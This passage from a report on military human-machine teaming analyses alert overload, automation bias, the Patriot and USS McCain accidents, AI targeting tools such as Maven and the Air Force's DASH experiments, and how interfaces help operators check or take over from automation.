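where p is the proportion of objects that are launchers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is small, f matters most. Raising detection from 95 to 99 per cent barely changes the share, which becomes 17 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent raises it to 49 per cent and reduces the review to about 10 minutes. A vendor who advertises "95 per cent accuracy" without a false-alarm rate and a realistic p has told the buyer very little.

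Human review removes many of the false alerts but not all. Suppose an unhurried operator judges 90 per cent of alerts correctly, whether they are true or false. The operator then approves about 8.5 launchers and 5 other objects, so 37 per cent of the approved targets are not launchers.

Now suppose that 1,000 new objects arrive every 20 minutes. These produce 59 alerts, but the operator can check only 40 in that time. After an hour, 57 alerts are waiting, about 9 of them real, and a new alert waits nearly half an hour. Approving the backlog without checking it would be wrong about five times in six, and dismissing it would miss those 9 launchers. The operator could also keep up by cutting each check from 30 seconds to 20. This response is the hardest to detect from outside, because the queue stays short and the operator still records a decision on every alert.

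Computer security teams already receive more alerts than they can deal with. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent false. Reviewing a day's alerts at 30 seconds each would take one person 37 hours. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who has the same problem and whose alert list shows a serious intrusion beside a notice about printer software. Some alerts never clear, so the technician learns to ignore the display.

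### Automation bias and complacency

Operators can also err by trusting a machine too readily. Complacency means monitoring automation too loosely because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on its advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking the evidence. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which the operator misses an event the software didn't flag, from errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice.

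In a classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. People caught 82 per cent of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. When supervising the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore depends a good deal on workload, and telling busy operators to pay more attention does not give them the time to do it.

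In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight task, with and without a computer aid. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the critical events. Those with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate gauges were in view.

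Experience offers only limited protection against accepting wrong recommendations. Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator in 1998, and all of them shut down the engine, although their other instruments showed no fire. About two thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group was right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

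Few experiments have measured automation bias in serving military personnel. In the largest study with a military task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, those who knew nothing tended to distrust it, and those who knew the most were less prone to either error. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could increase their bias. Nobody has yet tested this on soldiers, so the best military evidence comes from accidents.

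### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft was heading straight for them. Their equipment challenged it electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification system had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

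The display gave the crew a conclusion but little information to check it against. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft returning to base. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

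Commanders then restricted automatic firing, but on 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which draws on interviews with the psychologist John Hawley, a false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to "ready". The officer intended only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Unlike the first mistaken engagement, which people approved, this one seems to have happened without anyone deciding to fire.

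The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. It credited the system with engaging nine ballistic missiles, and it also found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Even if Patriot had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have identified about 4 friendly aircraft as missiles, along with the 9 real ones.

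The board recommended better electronic identification, a shared air picture, and more operator involvement and control, which would need new software, displays and training. Hawley, who studied the losses for the Army and was lead author of its 2005 report on Patriot's automation, reached similar conclusions. He blamed "undisciplined automation", meaning engineers had automated functions without working out what the crew would then do. He also blamed crews' uncritical trust in the automated system. Testers had seen the system misclassify tracks years before the war. He recommended redesigning the operator's role around real supervision and training crews to a much higher standard.

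This does not prove that more human control would have saved the Tornado. A more sceptical crew might also have fired with no reply from the aircraft, no wider air picture and a minute to decide. A reliable second source of identification would probably have helped more than another confirmation step.

### Showing the machine's plan, reasons and uncertainty

If a bare recommendation is hard to check, the interface can show more of the information behind it. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of what to show, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At level 1, the display shows what the software is doing or proposing. Level 2 adds the reasons for this and the constraints taken into account. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. For a drone, level 1 might show the proposed route, level 2 the missile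 battery it avoids, and level 3 a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission the software offered a first-choice plan and a backup. In three missions out of eight the first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more levels of the model, participants accepted and rejected plans more accurately and trusted the software more, while their workload and response time did not measurably increase.

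That result is encouraging, but software that is wrong three times in eight gives people a strong reason to read its reasoning. They may stop reading if it is wrong once in a hundred times. More detail does not always help. In a study by Julia Wright and colleagues, people using a route-planning aid for a simulated convoy accepted fewer bad suggestions when it showed its reasons. Complacency returned when the researchers added further information, which was harder to interpret. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of transparency, which mostly reported better awareness or performance without a consistent rise in workload.

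Ryseff (2024) argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that explaining AI recommendations makes people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate. He gives two reasons. People tend to believe a teammate who shows no sign of deceiving them, and AI never shows the usual signs. Explanations also describe how the software reached its answer, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to find the right one. A 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues supports his argument. More than 1,600 people judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school questions with AI advice, and explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

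Ryseff's second reason goes too far, because an explanation can also make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to verify, people relied less on wrong answers. The label "hostile vehicle, 92 per cent" gives the pilot nothing to check. If the display shows a close-up with the supposed launch rail outlined, beside last week's picture of the same spot, someone who knows launchers can check it in seconds. But Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI, writes for the Modern War Institute that the person assigned to work with the software is rarely someone who could audit its output.

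### Judging first, and slowing down

Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the operator has made an initial judgement, so that the software's label cannot influence it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This order therefore suits software that is no better than its operator, but when the software is much better, it leads operators to reject more good advice.

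Designers can also add deliberate obstacles to quick agreement. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with three such obstacles. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it. People disliked the designs that helped them most, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between approval screens.

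Conklin and colleagues propose adding friction to the cases that software handles alone. Their design passes fewer low-value alerts to a busy crew, sends some automatically handled cases back for human review, and records every case it hides. They have not tested this concept. Airport X-ray screening uses a related method: software occasionally inserts an image of a fictional threat to check whether the screener notices it. A targeting system could do the same with false recommendations, provided the test items can never reach a weapon.

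All of these measures take time. The table applies invented but plausible figures to the 59 alerts, which already need half an hour.

| Remedy | Extra time per alert | Extra time in total |
|---|---|---|
| Show the plan, reasons and uncertainty | 5 s | 5 min |
| Record the operator's judgement first | 10 s | 10 min |
| Wait before any decision | 30 s | 30 min |
| Wait only before an approval (13 or 14 alerts) | 30 s | 7 min |
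| Insert three test alerts | 30 s per test alert | 1.5 min |

Friction is practical when designers limit it to decisions that would do harm if wrong. A wait before every alert doubles review time, and an operator who has fallen behind would probably spend the wait looking at something else.

### AI planning tools in the US Air Force

The US Air Force has tested AI recommendations in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies build tools in about two weeks, and battle managers try them on simulated problems. The second sprint, in summer 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Some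 of the software's options were unworkable, such as using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's and reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 10 seconds per solution, one person would need 50 minutes to review the roughly 300 solutions one company produced for each problem, and nearly 17 hours to review all 6,000. In practice, software has to shorten the list first, so the operator approves one of the few options left by a ranking rule. A good interface would show that rule and let the operator change it.

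In the third sprint, people and software produced complete courses of action. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put participants under pressure and chosen problems outside their normal training. The company with the best tool had cleaned up and translated all the briefing data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for use, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making a plan.

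Comparing people with software does not show how well people review the software's plans. If 97 per cent of the plans are good, a reviewer sees about one bad plan in 33, and the complacency experiments suggest that such rare errors are easy to miss. A lieutenant who took part in the comparison called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Someone who edits a plan probably checks it more thoroughly than someone who only approves it.

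In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools in sequence to identify objects, match them with weapons and generate plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Connecting tools can also combine their errors. If each of the three tools were right 95 per cent of the time and failed independently, all three would be right about 86 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who saw only the final plan might not notice that an object had been misidentified at the start.

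Workload is the biggest gap in the published results. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helps run the experiments, collected workload data through its 711th Human Performance Wing, but the official accounts include no workload scores. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost says that a well-designed team of people and machines "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". She may be right, but the Air Force has not published the measurements behind that claim or a count of how often its reviewers approved a bad plan, and no outside body has confirmed either.

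### The Maven Smart System

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Palantir now builds it. Military Times describes a single interface that combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems and that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with detected targets marked. Using fewer systems should reduce interface load, but Stanley gave no measurements of it.

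US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day. These totals do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war and many people could have worked in parallel. If a proper check took 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people.

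There is little independent evidence on Maven's errors. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts its accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. That figure seems to come from tests reported in 2024, so current versions may do better, and it does not separate misses from false alarms. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven's use at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, but the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified, including its one recommendation.

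In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven's AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Because it is secret which strikes Maven assisted, comparing periods cannot show that the AI caused a change. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven had correctly detected the vehicle, but people still had to decide who was in it, and they had very little time to do so.

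### Saved attention and empty approval

Simple arithmetic strongly supports the claim that AI review saves attention. Without a detector, an operator who spent 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 objects would need more than eight hours. With one, the operator needs half an hour and misses half a launcher on average, probably fewer than a tired person would miss in an eight-hour search. An operator with seven hours to spare could spend five minutes on each alert and still finish early.

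Armed forces tend to use the saving to make more decisions instead. SIGNAL Media quotes the commander of the unit that hosts DASH as saying that a human will always make the final decision, but also that the available decisions are multiplying and arriving faster. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. He says that one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks in the Iran war. Nobody independent has checked this claim. If it is literally true, that person had about five minutes for all the work on each target, even working 12 hours a day without a break.

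Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from witnesses to Congress in September 2026, who said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the alert arithmetic. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, worries more about what happens after a strike. He argues that a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse if nobody compares the result with the recommendation.

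A commander can protect the saving by limiting how many recommendations reach each reviewer. When 59 alerts arrive and one operator has time for only 40, the system should send the other 19 to a second reviewer or hold them, and show the commander that they are waiting. Holding them will sometimes let a real launcher escape. The commander can then decide whether to accept that risk or add a reviewer, instead of leaving the operator to get through all 59 by checking less.

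## Keeping the operator able to take over

An operator who has no time to check a recommendation can sometimes hold it for later. But when the automation fails, the aircraft or ship keeps moving while the operator works out what has happened. The operator's chances of taking over successfully depend on how closely they were following the task and on what the display shows in the first half-minute.

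### The five steps of a takeover

Suppose one of the four aircraft in the worked case loses its satellite position signal and drifts towards a restricted zone. The pilot has to complete five steps before the aircraft is safe. The times are invented.

| Step | What the display must supply | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | An alert that stands out and names the aircraft | 3 |
| Learn the machine's state | The current mode, what the machine still controls, and who has control | 5 |
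| Understand the situation | Position, height and fuel, how they are changing, and nearby hazards | 12 |
| Choose a response | The options that remain and the time left for each | 5 |
| Act | A control that works as the pilot expects, and confirmation that the command took effect | 5 |
| Total | | 30 |

At 60 metres per second, the aircraft covers 1.8 km in the 30 seconds the pilot needs. If the zone is 1.2 km ahead, it enters the zone 10 seconds before the pilot has finished.

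A good map cannot help a pilot who has not noticed the failure. The National Academies make the same point about AI explanations, which help only once somebody looks at them. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking, and the failure of a reliable machine can be all four.

Trained crews can shorten the sequence by recognising a familiar fault and going straight to a rehearsed response, but this saves time only if they have identified the fault correctly.

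### What the out-of-the-loop experiments found

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make decisions in a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, which is software that applies stored rules. They compared manual control with four levels of automation, in which the system recommended a choice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or acted alone. The system then failed, and people had to decide unaided.

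People who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They took in the individual facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant, so the problem was not simply that they had stopped watching. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people some part in the decision, did less harm.

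Endsley and Kaber tested more levels of automation in 1999, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people dealt with targets moving across a radar-like screen, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out actions they had chosen. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

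Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, also varied how long the automation was on. People did a control task while watching for changes in a second task. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level ran the control task for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automatic control.

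Situation awareness and performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave better awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. Workload depended mostly on the time spent under automation, and people monitored the second task better when the main task was automated for longer. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation with a nearly identical design and thirty participants, names the best level as "batch processing", in which the person decides and the computer carries out the decisions.

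A designer therefore has two settings to choose, and the best value of each on its own may not make the best combination. The National Academies conclude that an intermediate level of automation improves the operator's awareness, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

These experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effects in military crews than to their size. The participants had practised for hours, whereas a crew has months of training and may diagnose a fault faster. But a short session cannot show how skills fade over a year of monitoring, and people who meet several failures in one session come to expect them. A military crew may also be tired, frightened or busy with something else. Slower recovery after passive monitoring also appears in the broader set of experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, so it is a sound basis for design.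 Setting a limit in seconds for crews to take over requires measuring those crews on their own equipment.

### Mode confusion

A mode is a machine state that determines what the controls do. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another, so an action that would be correct in the first has the wrong effect.

On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, the same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Dialling in 3.3 degrees would take the aircraft down at roughly 800 feet per minute, but in the other mode almost the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. In 1992 an A320 descended far too steeply and hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators considered confusion between the two modes one of the most likely explanations.

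Showing the mode is necessary but often not enough. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots failed to detect 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, although a green box appeared briefly around each new mode on the main flight display. Some pilots also wrongly assumed that every automatic mode for climbing and descending took its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. A label cannot correct that mistake, because the pilot reads it correctly and still expects the wrong behaviour.

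### USS John S. McCain

In the early morning of 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain entered the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways, with 14 people on its bridge. At 5:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the engines at the same time. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles at another console.

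According to Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History*, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helmsman's console while moving the throttles. They also unlinked the two throttles, so each one controlled only its own propeller shaft. The helmsman, who had been holding a little right rudder against the current, found he no longer controlled the rudder and reported a loss of steering. The ship began to turn slowly to the left.

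The captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman pulled back a throttle, but this slowed only the left shaft, and the faster right shaft tightened the turn. Three minutes later a sailor at the emergency steering station in the stern took control. That station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard left. At about 5:24 the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

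The steering and engines worked throughout. The crew did not know which station controlled the steering, and they lost track of the ships around them while trying to find out.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* lists the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also cites the use of a backup manual mode, in which one station could take over steering without agreement from the crew at the other. Findings reprinted by PassageMaker add that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console.

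The Navy decided in 2019 to put physical throttles back on its destroyers, with work to start within 18 to 24 months, according to Professional Mariner's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision*. Rear Admiral William Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that this was probably the fleet's "number-one feedback". He said no Navy specification had covered the design of the bridge, so shipbuilders had largely decided it. The Navy also set up a group to make bridges more alike and required ships to adopt watch schedules that let sailors sleep at the same time each day.

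Two levers side by side would have helped with the throttles. Task & Purpose quotes the NTSB's view that physical throttles give immediate feedback by touch and make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. Levers would not have stopped the accidental transfer of steering. Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision* reports that the NTSB asked the Navy to direct these ships to use computer-assisted steering, which has a safeguard against such transfers. This change was cheaper than levers and dealt with the error that began the sequence.

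### The Predator B at Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator B, a 10,000-pound uncrewed aircraft, along the Mexican border from a ground station with two almost identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and an agent worked its camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control of the aircraft to the camera console.

Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft, as the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains:

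| Position | On the console that flies | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle. A checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers before moving control.

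On 25 April 2006 a drone pilot's console froze. He moved control to the camera console without using the checklist, and the engine stopped. In SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, he says he was in a "hurry". He saw that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The camera console's main display was not showing engine data, because camera operators do not use that data. Another screen showed the fault, but among other warnings in no order of priority, and the system sounded the same tone for every kind of fault.

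The pilot could not tell whether the second console had also frozen, so he sent the aircraft onto the automatic route it follows when it loses its radio link. Without engine power, it glided below radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The NTSB found that the second console was working and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had stopped the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way and restarted it.

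The NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor as part of the probable cause. But the organisation had given him little protection. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice before take-off on the day of the accident, and staff had treated this as routine. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B.

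After the accident, designers proposed blocking any transfer while the two consoles' levers are in different positions. A block is better than a checklist because a hurried pilot cannot skip it. But if the first console has frozen, the system may be unable to detect its lever positions, and the block could prevent a transfer that the pilot needs. Designers would have to add an override or give the fuel valve its own lever.

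### Showing who has control, and what physics allows

Both accidents suggest the same inexpensive measure, a permanent display at every station showing the current mode and who controls what. Because operators miss many mode changes, a transfer of control should also take two actions: one station offers control and the other accepts it. Both displays then confirm the result. This procedure adds a few seconds and needs an exception for a station that has frozen.

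A mode display helps with faults that the designer foresaw, but to handle other faults the operator needs to see how the process is behaving. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for this purpose in the late 1980s. "Ecological" refers to the operator's working environment. The designer works out the limits that physics and the system's purpose impose, such as the conservation of mass and energy, then displays the measurements so that any breach is visible.

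An aircraft's energy makes a good example. Adding the energy of motion to the height gives the "energy height":

energy height = h + v²/(2g)

Here h is the height, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 3,000 metres and 60 m/s, the energy height is about 3,183 metres. Suppose the engine loses power and the autopilot holds the height by letting the speed fall to 50 m/s. The altimeter still reads 3,000 metres, but the energy height drops to about 3,127. A pilot who sees that line falling in level flight knows the engine is not supplying enough power, even if no alarm covers the cause. In the Predator accident, such a line on the second console could have drawn the pilot's attention to the engine.

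In 2008 Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The displays improved situation awareness when the operators had no written procedure for the scenario, mainly while they were detecting the problem, but brought no clear benefit when a procedure existed. A designer would want this result, because operators are there to handle unforeseen faults.

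The method requires a lot of analysis, and its displays take up space and need training. It suits tasks governed by known laws, such as managing fuel, energy or radio range, better than tasks that depend on judging an enemy's intentions. For a radar track, the display can still compare the object's speed and climb with what a missile or an airliner can do, which gives the operator a check that doesn't depend on the software's label.

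### Warning early and degrading gradually

An early warning gives the operator time for all five steps. If an aircraft is sinking at 5 m/s and the pilot needs 30 seconds, the alert has to come at least 150 metres above the minimum safe height. An alert 50 metres above it leaves only 10 seconds. But if normal flying often takes the aircraft within 150 metres of that height, most early alerts will be false, and the pilot will learn to ignore them. An alert based on both height and rate of descent avoids some false alerts because it doesn't sound when the aircraft is low but level.

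Automation can also give the operator more time to take over by shutting off its functions one at a time. An autopilot that loses its position signal might stop following the route but keep the wings level and hold its altitude. By contrast, on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at night after ice blocked the speed sensors. The flight controls also changed to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The crew never understood what the aircraft was doing, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

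When automation degrades gradually, each partly working state is another mode for the operator to confuse with the rest. Gradual degradation can also hide a fault until it is severe. Bainbridge warned that automatic control may camouflage a failure by correcting for it, and suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously. A system can degrade gradually and still make its failure obvious if it keeps the aircraft steady but immediately alerts the operator that this is taking more correction than usual.

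### Regular manual practice

Practice maintains the skills an operator needs to take over. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots' manual flying depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on their long-term experience. The National Academies also cite a 2016 study by Volz and colleagues in which periods of manual work helped people retain their skills. Practice can help monitoring too. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people who did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterwards.

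People do the task less well than the machine while they practise, so a commander can schedule manual control for quiet periods and leave dangerous failures to the simulator. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 2,000 flying hours and a pilot flies 500 hours a year. The pilot will meet one every four years on average, but a monthly simulator session with two failures provides 24 a year. Trainers should vary the faults and record which ones each pilot has practised. The Predator pilot's training records did not specify which emergencies he had covered. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the sessions should also include problems that the checklists do not solve.

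### Shifting tasks when workload rises

Adaptive automation is meant to keep the operator involved in normal conditions and to help only when the load is too high. Parasuraman (2009) describes a test with simulated uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles in which people identified targets, planned routes, answered messages and watched for changes on a map. In one condition, software always helped them recognise targets, and in another it helped only when they had begun to miss changes on the map. Both kinds of help gave better results than manual work, and the adaptive kind improved change detection and reduced workload more than the constant kind.

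*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because the operator's attention slips. A system can therefore return tasks to an operator who has been idle for long enough. It should also relieve the specific kind of load the operator is under. For example, a system using the speech-workload software that Fortune and colleagues built could let an operator who is talking constantly answer a message by touch.

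When a system shifts tasks without announcing it, the operator can be wrong about who is controlling what, as people were on the McCain. If a system shifted tasks ten times in a mission, an operator who missed changes as often as Boeing's pilots did would miss three or four of them. A shift may also come when the operator is busy and has the least attention to spare for noticing it.

Designers can reduce the confusion by announcing each shift and making shifts rare. For example, the software might take over a task when the operator's load passes 80 per cent and offer it back only after the load has stayed below 50 per cent for two minutes. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the task from repeatedly changing hands. The software should keep the task until the operator accepts it.

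Ballas (1992) studied simulated cockpit tasks that switched between automatic and manual control. Interfaces that let people act directly on a picture of the task made the return to manual control smoother, but acting on it directly could harm performance on another manual task done at the same time.

### When there are only seconds

Some engineers argue that trying to keep the operator ready to take over is misplaced, because a person who has been monitoring cannot do so within a few seconds. They think the machine should fail safely by itself, and people should set its limits beforehand.

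After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, the NTSB found that Boeing had underestimated how long pilots take to respond when the nose pitches down amid several alerts (WRVO, 2019). Boeing had assumed about four seconds, but a congressional investigation later found that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, car drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

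Failing safely also requires a carefully planned safe state. The Predator B had one in principle. If it lost its link, it would fly a preset loop until the link returned or it ran out of fuel and crashed. The NTSB found that planners had not thought enough about keeping the route away from populated areas, and that pilots did not know where the aircraft would go first. One pilot set the lost-link altitude at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. Setting limits beforehand thus moves the operator's errors to an earlier stage, when there is more time to catch them but no immediate sign that anything is wrong.

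For each failure, a designer can compare the time before harm occurs with the time nearly all crews need to take over. If 95 per cent of crews can take over within 40 seconds, the designer can let the operator handle a fault that allows two minutes, but one that allows ten seconds has to trigger an automatic response. The operator still needs to know about that response, since he or she will have to take over the aircraft in whatever state the response leaves it.

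The safe state for a weapon is usually to stop firing, but an air-defence battery that stops during a missile attack leaves people unprotected. Its crew can decide in advance which area the automatic mode covers, how long it lasts, how many missiles it may fire and what kinds of track it may engage. Limits set too broadly would not have saved the aircraft that Patriot misclassified, so the crew has to review them whenever friendly aircraft begin to use the area.

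Designers should avoid reducing operators to watching a machine while still holding them to blame for what it does. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) calls turning active controllers into passive monitors a problematic choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. If a machine acts within ten seconds and its operator needs thirty to respond, the people who set and approved the machine's limits are responsible for that action.

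## Testing the interface and judging whether control is real

Before a crew depends on a system, whoever accepts or rejects it needs evidence that operators can keep up at the busiest moments, catch the machine's mistakes and take over when it fails. Testing usually starts with the cheapest method. Early tests can be enough to reject a bad design, but only trials with operators can show that a design works.

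| Stage | What to measure | What should stop acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection against standards | Departures from the standard, ranked by the harm they could do | The display hides the machine's mode or who controls it, or an urgent alarm resembles a routine one |
| Task walkthrough | Number of steps, predicted time, facts the operator has to remember | One likely slip causes irreversible harm, or the task takes longer than the time available |
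| Simulation with representative operators | Times, errors, missed events, peak workload, takeover success | Operators exceed a limit on misses or wrong approvals that the buyer set beforehand |
| Field trials | The same, with real radio links, tired crews and heavy traffic | Results are clearly worse than in simulation, or the machine surprises its crew after losing its link |

### From inspection to field trials

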